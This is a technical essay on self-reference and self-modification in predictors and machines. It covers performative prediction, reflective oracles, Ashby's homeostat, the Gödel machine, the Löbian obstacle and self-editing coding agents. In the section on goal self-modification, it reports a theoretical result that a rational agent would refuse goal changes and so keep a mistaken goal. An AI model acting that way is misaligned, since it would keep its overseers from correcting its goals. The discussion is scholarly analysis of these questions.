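The British physicist Donald MacKay, who wrote about brains and information, applied this kind of reasoning to free choice around 1960. Suppose a scientist can predict a woman's next choice from a complete description of her brain. If she hears the prediction and believes it, her brain changes, so the description is out of date. The scientist could allow for this by looking for a prediction that will be correct once she believes it. MacKay replied that she would still not be obliged to believe such a prediction, because it would be true only if she believed it.

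Whether a suitable prediction exists depends on the person. Here are three people choosing a drink:

| Person | Choice if told "tea" | Choice if told "coffee" | Predictions that stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | Coffee | Tea | None |
| Suggestible | Tea | Coffee | Both |
| Settled | Coffee | Coffee | "Coffee" |

MacKay's argument works for the first two. The settled person will have coffee whatever she believes, so she would be mistaken to reject that prediction. MacKay was right that nobody can give her an account of her whole brain that stays accurate however she responds to it, but others can still predict many of her choices, even when they tell her the prediction.

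Economists faced the same problem with published forecasts. If farmers hear that the price of a crop will be high, they may plant more of it and so bring the price down. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that a correct public forecast can still exist, and Herbert Simon argued the same for elections. Both papers used L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In the simplest case, the forecast and the resulting vote share both lie between 0 and 100 per cent. If the share changes without jumps as the forecast changes, its graph against the forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal and the forecast is correct.

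Suppose voters favour the underdog. A candidate gets 60 per cent of the vote if the published forecast is 50, and loses 0.4 points for each point the forecast is above 50. A pollster who publishes 60 will see a result of 56, and one who publishes 56 will see 57.6. The correct forecast is about 57.1, because publishing it produces the same result. If the election could be repeated many times and the pollster published the previous result each time, the forecasts would approach 57.1.

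Suppose voters react more strongly, so that the candidate loses 1.5 points for each point added to the forecast. The correct forecast is 54, but if the pollster publishes each result as the next forecast, the forecasts run 60, 45, 67.5, 33.75 and keep swinging more widely. They would settle at 54 if the pollster instead published the midpoint between the last forecast and the last result each time. A correct forecast exists in either case, so the failure comes from the pollster's procedure.

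Voters may also prefer to back the likely winner. Suppose a candidate gets 50 per cent of the vote after a forecast of 50, and 1.5 points more or less for each point the forecast is above or below that. Suppose also that each side has loyal supporters making up 20 per cent of voters, so the candidate's share stays between 20 and 80. Forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 would then all be correct. A pollster could decide the election by choosing which of them to publish, and the forecast would still be accurate.

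Brouwer's theorem also requires that the result not jump as the forecast changes. If voters care only about who is ahead, the candidate might get 45 per cent after any forecast of 50 or more and 55 per cent after any lower one, so no published number would be correct. Even when a correct forecast exists, the pollster has to know how voters react to forecasts to find it, which may be harder than finding out how they intend to vote.

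### Models that change their own data

The same thing happens when an organisation acts on the output of a machine-learning model. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cases. The model has parameters θ, and using it produces data Z with a distribution D(θ) that depends on them. A loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model does. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it brings about:

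$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A performatively optimal model instead has the lowest loss of all models when each is judged on its own data:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to the bank, shows the difference. Two equally large groups of applicants would default 70 and 30 per cent of the time if the bank treated them alike. The bank's forecast for each group pushes that group's default rate further from 50 per cent, by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50. For the riskier group, a forecast of 70 per cent leads to a rate of 74, a forecast of 74 leads to 74.8, and repeated retraining settles at 75, where the model is stable and its forecasts are accurate.

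The optimal model forecasts a default rate of 83.3 per cent for the riskier group, whose actual rate is then 76.7 per cent. Yet its average squared error for individual applicants is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model. Exaggerating the risk lowers this error because it pushes applicants towards more predictable outcomes. A bank that judged models only by this error would prefer the optimal model, even though it drives more of the riskier applicants into default.

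Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that the best parameters are sharply defined, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, Banach's theorem implies that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. For a forecast of a single number judged by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The voters who reacted by 0.4 points to each point of change in the forecast met this condition, but those who reacted by 1.5 points did not.

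A stable model exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the data shift at a limited rate, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded range. But retraining can fail to converge even when the model hardly affects the data. In one of the paper's examples, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the data point y equals εθ, and the loss is proportional to yθ. The only stable value is 0. But if θ starts above 0, y is positive, so retraining chooses −1, and then y is negative, so retraining chooses 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, because this loss has no curvature. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the conditions on curvature, smoothness and sensitivity fails.

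Many organisations adjust a model a little at a time instead of refitting it completely. The 2020 theorem for this procedure needed a much smaller ε. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proved that the original threshold, γ/β, is enough, and that beyond it gradual updates can fail at any step size. For example, if voters prefer a winner and a pollster's forecast starts slightly above 50, the result will be higher still, so even a small step towards the result moves the forecast away from 50.

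Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how strongly the loss responds to the data, but this bound can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that the only stable model may be the worst one available.

For example, suppose a music service promotes a genre at a level θ, which costs θ²/2 and earns zθ, where z is the audience's taste for the genre. Promotion brings taste to 0.75θ. At θ = 1 the service makes 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Retraining treats the current taste of 0.75 as fixed and lowers promotion to match it. Taste then falls to 0.56 and profit to 0.14. Each further round lowers promotion, taste and profit again. Retraining meets the condition for convergence here, but all three converge to zero, which is the lowest profit that any level of promotion would give.

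The original theory also assumes that only the model changes the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows for outside causes. If they account for a share α of the distribution, the permitted sensitivity rises to γ/((1 − α)β), so it doubles when α is one half. But outside changes also move the stable point, and retraining may follow a target that never settles.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

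In all these cases someone outside the model compares forecasts with results. An embedded agent has to predict a world that contains its own predictions. AIXI can't do this because no hypothesis on its list describes a world with AIXI in it. An agent has what economists call a grain of truth if its list includes the true world with a probability above zero. A theorem from 1962 guarantees that such an agent's predictions will converge to the truth.

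Adding the agent to its own list does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using two agents. If the first agent adds the second agent's policy to its list, its own best policy may change. The second agent then has to add this new policy to its list, which may change its policy in turn. The lists have to be a fixed point, where they contain the agents that use them.

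In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found such a fixed point using what they called a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

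The oracle avoids the paradox by giving random answers. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always says yes, the machine always outputs 0, and if the oracle always says no, the machine always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. This is the equation x = 1 − x again, with the solution 1/2 now a probability.

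Fallenstein and colleagues used a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem to prove that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently. The oracle's answers still don't show whether a machine will ever stop. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle can assign any probability from 0.3 to 0.5 to the machine outputting 1, as long as it uses the same number in every answer.

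An agent like AIXI that uses a reflective oracle can include itself among its hypotheses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later showed that a computer can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that eventually become correct, though it can never be sure when they have. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider this better than any result proved for AIXI itself. They call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Its only serious limitation, in their view, is that the agent has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

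### A universal predictor and an echo

A simpler idea was to have the agent treat its own actions as part of the world it predicts. AIXI predicts only its perceptions, given its actions. A universal predictor, which weighs every program that might generate a sequence, could instead predict the whole sequence of actions and perceptions. Most researchers assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter examined how.

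In their test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and then perceives the same digit. AIXI's predictor learns this rule whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never comes to reliably assign a high probability to the next perception matching the action it was just given. The total probability it assigns to the correct perceptions, given the actions, shrinks towards zero.

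The predictor's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop or get stuck before producing another digit. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, the predictor learns every environment without randomness, including the echo, whatever the actions. The original predictor therefore stops expecting the wrong digit, but keeps some probability for the possibility that no further digit will come. Whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance is still an open problem.

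The failure may never affect a real agent of this kind. No program can generate the harmful sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses them. They do not know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce one. So they have shown that the agent is not guaranteed to learn well in every case, but not that it would behave badly.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues keep the joint prediction but change the list of hypotheses so that it includes the agent. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, is a program that produces both the agent's actions and its perceptions. After each action or perception, the agent raises the weight of the universes that predicted it well. The agent's predictions of its own actions serve as a self-model, and its predictions of perceptions given actions serve as a model of the environment. The agent can therefore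 learn about other agents from its own behaviour if some of the likely universes give those agents programs similar to its own.

One kind of agent chooses an action by working out what it should expect to happen, given that it takes that action. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If this kind of agent is 90 per cent sure the other player will make the same choice it does, it expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the other player's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting gains at least a point whatever that choice is.

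Meulemans and colleagues defend the first way of reasoning on the grounds that an embedded agent's choice is part of the world's development rather than an intervention from outside. They also prove that a universal prior, which favours short programs, always links beliefs about oneself to beliefs about the environment. Describing a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit program requires specifying the program only once. That description is shorter than one of a universe with two unrelated programs of that length, so the prior makes the universe with copies far more probable. The proof shows that an agent with this prior will see its choice as evidence about its twin. It doesn't settle whether a rational agent should act on this evidence, which decision theorists still dispute.

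Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles and a new device, the reflective universal inductor, so that an agent's hypotheses can include universes that contain the agent. The inductor is a predictor that averages over universes whose inhabitants can consult it. They prove that it exists and that its predictions converge to the truth in every universe it averages over, but they do not know whether it is unique. Unlike a reflective oracle, it gives no arbitrary weight to programs that run forever. However, every agent has to start from the same prior and can query the inductor only a limited number of times before each action, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future. Agents that use a reflective oracle can have different priors and plan without that limit.

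Good predictions do not guarantee good decisions. Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which an agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, otherwise relies on its self-model, and never learns to act as well as its beliefs allow. Their example disproved a conjecture about Self-AIXI, an earlier self-predicting agent that plans only one step ahead.

Even an agent that plans without limit can be trapped by its beliefs. For example, an agent that has always turned left might believe that turning right would be a sign that it lives in a universe without rewards. It keeps turning left, so nothing contradicts the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best. Like the pollster who could publish 20 or 80, the agent makes its own prediction come true, and the prediction's accuracy doesn't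 show that the outcome is good.

The theory also depends on a shared oracle. Agents that consult it can predict one another without reasoning endlessly about what the other expects them to expect, because the oracle's answers are already consistent. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this consistency is "precomputed", that no computer could run their agents exactly, and that practical approximations will probably lack a grain of truth. They suggest that a neural network trained on records of interacting agents could play a similar role, since it predicts without simulating the whole regress, but their theorems do not cover such a network.

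### Whether eigenforms add anything

A mathematician could object that "eigenform" is only a new name for a fixed point. Banach's and Brouwer's theorems are older than cybernetics, and the Church–Curry construction came from logic. The proofs about retraining and reflective oracles use fixed-point theorems without drawing on von Foerster's work. Rocha, who is sympathetic to von Foerster, describes his eigenvalues in standard dynamical-systems terms as attractors, the states towards which a system tends.

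Kauffman calls the theory of eigenforms "a sweeping generalization of quantum mechanics", and derives Heisenberg's relation between position and momentum from a simple model of successive observations. But he sets one quantity in the model equal to Planck's constant divided by the particle's mass, and replaces each time interval Δt with iΔt. He therefore assumes the distinctive features of Heisenberg's relation, Planck's constant and the imaginary number, rather than deriving them from the model.

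Kauffman's better argument is that a fixed point may lie in "a newly created domain", as i does for −1/x. He applies this to von Foerster's sentence "I am the observed relation between myself and observing myself", which defines "I" as a fixed point of an operation on observers. The equation shows that the definition is circular without being contradictory, but it doesn't show that anything satisfies the definition or that only one thing does.

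*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) offers a related defence, arguing that self-reference that is paradoxical when taken all at once can be harmless when it unfolds over time. For instance, a circuit that inverts its own output switches on and off repeatedly. The paper also points out that some self-reference causes no trouble even in timeless logic. The set of all sets that belong to themselves can belong to itself without contradiction, unlike Russell's set of all sets that do not. The paper argues that scientists who ban self-reference to avoid paradox will be unable to describe living things, which constantly use and change descriptions of themselves.

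This is a good reason to study self-reference, but the tools that Abramsky and colleagues recommend include domain theory, which the logician Dana Scott began to develop around 1969. Domain theory adds a value for "no information yet" and considers only operations for which adding information to the input never removes any from the output. By Scott's theorem, every such operation that is also continuous has a least fixed point, which one can approach by starting with no information and repeating the operation. For "add one" and "not x", the process never gets beyond the starting value, as it should, since neither x = x + 1 nor x = not x has an ordinary solution. Eigenform theory has no theorem of its own comparable to Scott's, so the charge of renaming is right as a criticism of its mathematics.

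Von Foerster's interpretation of objects as stable results of an observer's activity is more than a new name, but "halve and add one" models it poorly. An observer whose perceptions all settled at 2 could not tell one starting point from another. An operation such as "round to the nearest whole number" would be more useful, since it has many fixed points and different inputs can lead to different ones. Rocha adds that an attractor does not represent anything merely by being stable. It helps an organism classify its surroundings only if similar events lead to the same attractor. Something outside the network, such as a training procedure or natural selection, has to shape the connections so that this happens.

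## Systems that change their own rules

A network's stable states can't represent anything until something has shaped its connections. Ashby asked whether a machine could shape its own. In 1948 he built one that appeared to, and in 1962 he argued that no machine changes its own rules. The machine he built doesn't contradict his later argument, because whether a rule has changed depends on which variables an observer counts as part of the machine.

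### Why a changing rule is still a rule

In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), Ashby took a system's organization to be the rule that leads from each state to the next. A self-organizing system would therefore have to change this rule. The obvious way to allow that is to let the rule depend on the state. Suppose a counter doubles its number whenever the number is below 10, and otherwise subtracts 7. Starting from 3, it goes to 6, 12, 5, 10 and back to 3. An observer might say that the counter switches between two rules, but a single table lists every step, and the table never changes. If f_x is the rule that applies in state x, then

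x′ = f_x(x) = g(x),

where x′ is the next state and g is an ordinary fixed rule.

The rule can really change if it depends on something other than x. Let a be the setting of a second machine:

x′ = f_a(x) and a′ = h(a, x).

Someone who watches only x will see its rule change whenever a changes. But x needs the second machine to make that change. If we count that machine as part of the system, the state becomes the pair (x, a), and the two equations together form one fixed rule for pairs. In his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi summarizes the argument and says that including the second machine returns you to the starting point, a system with a fixed rule.

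Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, concludes that only a higher-level system can change the rules of a lower one. Two tennis players who want new rules, for example, have to stop the match, agree on the change and start again. The equations above don't support this conclusion, because x also affects a and neither is higher than the other. A computer keeps its program and its data in the same memory, so a program can overwrite itself while it runs. Every line of the program may be different by the end, although the processor still executes instructions in the same way.

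Berrisford leaves open whether a Turing machine could reorganize itself. A universal one can, in the sense that matters to a programmer, because its fixed table can execute any program on its tape, including one that replaces itself. Ashby's argument therefore does not limit how much a machine's behaviour can change. Like the law of requisite variety, it does not rest on experiment. It is useful because it forces anyone who describes a self-changing machine to say which part of the description stays fixed.

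### Fuses and spontaneous change

Fifteen years earlier, Ashby had seemed to argue the opposite. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), he coined the term "self-organizing system" in a 1947 paper to show that a strictly deterministic machine could still change its own organization.

Ashby's 1947 argument depends on what he called step-functions, variables that stay constant for a time and then jump. The resistance of a fuse, for example, hardly changes until the current reaches a certain strength, and then it suddenly becomes very high. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby considers a machine with two ordinary variables, A and B, and one step-function, S. While S stays constant, A and B follow one pattern. When they reach a critical state, S jumps, and they begin to follow another. An observer who can't see S finds nothing in A or B to explain the change and will probably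 call it spontaneous.

Ashby used this to settle an old quarrel between people who held that living organisms are determinate and people who held that they can change spontaneously. He thought both could be right if the first group meant all the variables and the second meant only those they could see. He also proved a converse, that if a completely isolated machine shows several characteristic ways of behaving, it must contain step-functions that interact with the variables under observation.

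So the 1947 paper describes A and B, and the 1962 paper describes A, B and S.

Shalizi accepts the 1962 argument but doubts that it addresses what most people mean by self-organization. His own definition, in *Self-Organization* (1997), covers anything whose organization tends to increase without outside help, whether or not its rule changes. He later made it precise by measuring organization as statistical complexity, roughly the information about a process's past needed to predict its future as well as possible. A series of fair coin tosses has a statistical complexity of zero, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. A series that alternates between heads and tails has one bit, because predicting the next result requires knowing the last one. A system that started out like the coin and settled into the alternation would have organized itself, even under a fixed rule.

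The objection is fair as a point about usage, and Shalizi's definition is more useful for a crystal or a flock of starlings. But Ashby's definition is the relevant one for a designer who wants to know whether an AI system will still follow its original instructions after it has edited them, because that question is about rules.

### Von Foerster's sealed box

Von Foerster reached a similar conclusion from physics. He said "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" at a 1959 conference on the subject, and his talk was published the next year as *On Self-Organizing Systems and Their Environments*.

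He imagined a closed universe containing a system and its environment, with no heat passing in or out. If the system becomes more orderly, its entropy falls. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the entropy of the whole to fall, so the environment's entropy must rise by at least as much. If the system is sealed off by itself, its entropy can no longer fall, so it can't organize itself. One region inside it may still be becoming more orderly, but sealing off that region gives the same result, as it does for ever smaller regions.

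Von Foerster kept the term "self-organizing system" anyway, for systems in constant contact with an environment that supplies both energy and order. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* attributes to him the view that organisms and their environments organize themselves only when taken together. This is misleading because he calculated that the two together become less orderly.

To measure order he used Shannon's redundancy,

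R = 1 − H/H_m,

where H is the system's entropy and H_m is the highest entropy it could have. R is 0 in complete disorder and 1 in perfect order, and a system organizes itself while R is rising. This can happen in two ways. H can fall while H_m stays the same, as when parts that moved independently become linked. Or H_m can rise while H stays the same. A system that spends equal time in each of its four possible states has an H and an H_m of 2 bits, so R is 0. If it grows until it has sixteen possible states, but still divides its time equally among four, H_m is 4 bits and R is 0.5.

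The sealed-box argument is about thermodynamic entropy, but the measure of order uses Shannon entropy. Von Foerster moves from one to the other without showing that they match, which is the kind of step Ashby had warned about. His practical conclusion still holds: a machine that adapts needs a power supply and surroundings regular enough for an adaptation to be worth keeping.

### Four magnets

Ashby's homeostat consisted of four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that dipped a wire into a trough of water. The wire picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's angle, and the unit sent out a current in proportion. Each unit received the currents of the other three through coils that pushed its magnet to one side or the other. Before reaching its coil, each current passed through a commutator, which set the direction of its effect, and a potentiometer, which set its strength.

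This is the machine's fast feedback loop. With some settings, the magnets return to the centre whenever someone pushes them away, while with others they swing out faster and faster.

The slow loop replaced bad settings. When a magnet diverged by about 45 degrees, its unit's current became strong enough to close a relay. The relay moved a rotary switch, called a uniselector, to a new position, which changed the strength and direction of a connection. If the magnet was still too far out two or three seconds later, the switch moved again. The machine had four switches with 25 positions each, giving 390,625 possible combinations. Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability. The magnets' angles represented essential variables, and the machine kept changing its own settings until the angles stayed within their limits.

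A simplified pair of units shows what the slow loop has to find. Let x and y be the angles of two magnets, which change at the rates

−x + sy for x, and −y + hx for y.

The operator sets h by hand, and the switch sets s. The pair is stable if hs is less than 1. Suppose h is 2 and s is −2, so hs is −4. If the operator reverses the connection, h becomes −2 and hs becomes 4, and the magnets move away from the centre. The relay closes and the switch starts to move. If the switch can set s to any whole number from −3 to 3, then 0, 1, 2 and 3 are all stable, and the switch stops at the first of these it reaches. In one of Ashby's experiments with two real units, the operator reversed one connection, and the first new switch position happened to reverse the other, which compensated exactly.

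Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will increase every roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also increase the roll at first, but the growing error would make its switches move until they reached a setting that levelled the plane.

Ashby's homeostat could deal with conditions he had not thought of when he built it. He once joined two of its magnets with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together. The system became unstable, and its switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings depended on the fibre.

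In his introduction to a reprint of the 1962 paper, Jeffrey Goldstein attributes everything new in the homeostat's behaviour to random resetting by its upper level, not to any innate tendency to change. He is right, but Ashby took the switch values from a published table of random numbers and then wired them in, so the next setting depended only on the switch's current position. The eight variables, four angles and four switch positions, followed one fixed rule, as the 1962 argument requires.

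The available settings, the order in which they came up and the 45-degree limit stayed fixed. Ashby had chosen the limit, which determined which settings the machine kept.

He knew that this choice could go wrong. If a machine's critical states don't match the real limits of its essential variables, it may pursue an inappropriate goal or fail to act when it is in danger. His real example is a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Several times, her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. The girl's ability to learn seemed intact, but she lacked the pain that should have prompted her to learn.

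### How long the search takes

The homeostat also did not retain earlier adaptations. If it adapted to one environment and then to another, it had to start over when the first returned, unless its setting happened to suit both. When Ashby repeatedly reversed a connection, the switches kept moving until they reached a setting that was stable either way.

He calculated how quickly this search becomes impractical as the number of environments grows. Suppose a setting has one chance in ten of being stable in any given environment, the chances are independent, and the machine takes a second on average to find a setting that is stable in one environment. Finding a setting that is stable in N environments then takes an average of 10^(N−1) seconds. That is 100 seconds for three environments and about 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

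Adding variables has the same effect. Suppose a system has 1,000 variables, and each has an even chance of becoming stable in any second. Everything depends on whether the successes have to coincide:

| How the variables settle | Average time |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each keeping its success | 33 minutes |
| Side by side, each keeping its success | About 11 seconds |

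(Ashby printed eight minutes and half a second for the last two, which do not follow from his own formulas, but nothing in his argument depends on the difference.)

A crystal forms in a solution for the same reason. Once a few molecules have joined, another can attach before the rest are in place. If billions of molecules all had to be in the right place at the same moment, no crystal would form.

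So, as Ashby said, a brain with ten billion nerve cells can't be a large homeostat. He spent the rest of the book on systems whose parts are connected at some times and independent at others. If the parts were always independent, they would not form one animal. A learner driver who tries to change gear finds the car heading for the pavement, and only later learns to change gear without disturbing the steering. Ashby argued that adaptation requires keeping unrelated activities separate as much as it requires joining related ones.

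*Design for a Brain* argues that a system can improve by trial and error more easily when its parts are largely independent. This is probably the book's most durable idea, since it applies to any machine that improves this way. A program made of separate modules, for example, can keep a better module when it finds one, while a program in which every line affects every other has to find all its improvements at once.

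### Outplaying the designer

In his 1952 article "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", Ashby responded to the old objection that a machine can contain only what its maker put into it. He argued that the maker needs to supply only a source of random variations and a test that keeps the successful ones, not the good moves themselves.

Suppose a designer plays chess better than 99 per cent of the strategies that a machine might generate at random. If the machine generates 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one is better than the designer is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 per cent. The machine can find the good ones by playing them against each other, which requires the designer to recognise checkmate but not to know how to bring it about.

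Search time is again the weak point. If only one random strategy in a trillion beats the designer, the machine will need about a trillion attempts, unless it can improve a strategy piece by piece. But Ashby had asked whether a machine could outplay its designer, and it turned out that one could. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, began with random moves and became stronger than the best existing chess programs by playing against itself. Its designers had supplied the rules of chess, the learning procedure and the definition of a win.

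Ashby also thought that selection required little specification. To make an ordinary system with 1,000 variables stable, an engineer has to adjust at least 1,000 parameters correctly. For an ultrastable system of the same size, he counted about six things to specify, and the machine finds the rest if it has time.

Ashby later went further and argued that selection needs no designer. In a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes, he reasons that most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system that goes to equilibrium selects, in the sense that it leaves many states and keeps a few. Shalizi objects that some systems never settle. Certain chaotic systems without friction wander over nearly all the states open to them without favoring any. Even where Ashby is right, this kind of selection guarantees only that whatever survives is stable, like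 a ball at the bottom of a hole. It produces good chess only if somebody or something makes bad chess unstable.

### Proof instead of trial

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, does not use trial and error. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) calls it the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and gets better at doing so.

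The machine runs an ordinary program alongside one that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, what is known about the environment, the machine's initial code and the utility it is supposed to maximise. The search program looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

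The proof compares making the present rewrite with continuing to search, which would leave open every better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof that the present rewrite is preferable therefore accounts for those later rewrites too, and Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms.

The condition is hard to meet because some good rewrites will have no proof, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and others will have proofs too long to find. Nobody knows how to write axioms that describe a realistic environment well enough to prove much about it. In Ashby's terms, the hardware stays fixed, and the designer's axioms and utility function determine which rewrites are selected. A rewrite may replace these as well, but only if it is justified under the old ones.

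Approval becomes difficult when the new version also acts on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a faster successor that uses the same policy and theory. The agent is too slow to check each of the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general argument that the successor will act only when T proves the action is safe, and that whatever T proves is true.

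Write □P for "T proves P". The agent needs T to prove

□P → P

for every statement P of the form "this action is safe". But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 says that T can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P.

The proof uses a fixed point, a sentence L that is equivalent in T to □L → P ("if T proves L, then P"). Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves □L, because proofs in T can be verified in T, and from L and □L it proves P. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □L → □P. If T also proves □P → P, it can combine the two to prove □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L. It therefore proves □L, and from that P.

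An agent that could trust its successor in general could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, which would make the theory it trusts useless as a test of safety.

One way around this problem is for the successor to use a weaker theory, which the agent's own theory can prove sound. But then each generation is weaker than the last. If an agent starts with the strongest of 100 theories, each able to prove the next one sound, it can approve a line of at most 99 successors. Another approach is to give up certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that comes to trust its own future estimates. Extending this trust from beliefs to a successor's actions takes further work.

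The obstacle applies to the kind of guarantee we would most want about a more capable successor, which is why Demski and Garrabrant count it as part of robust delegation. A Gödel machine can still make changes whose benefit it can prove directly, such as a faster sorting routine, and the obstacle doesn't apply to an agent that relies on tests.

### Whether an agent would change its goals

An agent that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that the way an agent evaluates the future determines whether it would. In their model, with each action the agent also chooses what it will be like at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent.

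A robot's utility function might score each day from 0 to 1 by how clean the floors are. The robot gets 0.6 by cleaning. It could rewrite the function so that every day scores 1, but it would then have no reason to clean, and the original function would score those days 0.

| Agent | Standard for judging the future | Expected behaviour after the rewrite | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting |
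|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | No cleaning | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Cleaning as before | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | No cleaning | 0 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee that a new goal will alter its behaviour, so it is indifferent and may make the change by accident. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, a realistic agent makes only changes that are not a loss under its present utility function.

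This is reassuring if the designer gave the agent the right goal, but the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to keep a mistaken one. The result also assumes that the agent plans perfectly and can predict how it will behave after a change. Blandfort and Pawar found that language models are bad at predicting their own behavior even when nothing about them has changed. A real system could therefore judge changes by its current goal, as a realistic agent does, and still fail to foresee how a change would affect its behavior, as an ignorant agent does.

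### Coding agents that edit themselves

According to Zhang and colleagues, engineers who build self-improving systems have mostly replaced proof with statistical estimates or test results. This makes their systems closer to the homeostat than to Schmidhuber's machine.

The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI published in 2025. It starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets it read and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it propose a change to its own program. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Later rounds may start from any agent in the archive, including one that scored badly but might lead to better agents.

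The score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults that a program has to fix, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The changes were sensible, such as better tools for editing files and a step that compares several attempted solutions. Another self-editing agent of the same year, by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues, went from 17 to 53 per cent on part of SWE-bench. Newer models score far higher with programs that people wrote, so the size of the gains is more informative than the final scores.

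The archive solves the homeostat's problem by keeping successes available while the search continues, so improvements can come one after another, as in the second row of Ashby's table.

Two successors changed how agents are selected. The Huxley Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants are likely to do, because an agent that codes well isn't always good at improving itself. An agent it developed matched the best human-designed agents on a smaller version of SWE-bench. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but divides the process into periods so that the standard doesn't shift constantly.

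| System | What can change | What stays fixed | What selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | Connections between units | Stock of settings, 45-degree limit | A relay |
| Gödel machine | All the software | Hardware, and the axioms until a proof replaces them | Proof of higher expected utility |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program | The language model, the archive's rules | Scores on programming tests |
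| Huxley Gödel Machine | The agent's program | The language model, the search procedure | Estimated success of descendants |
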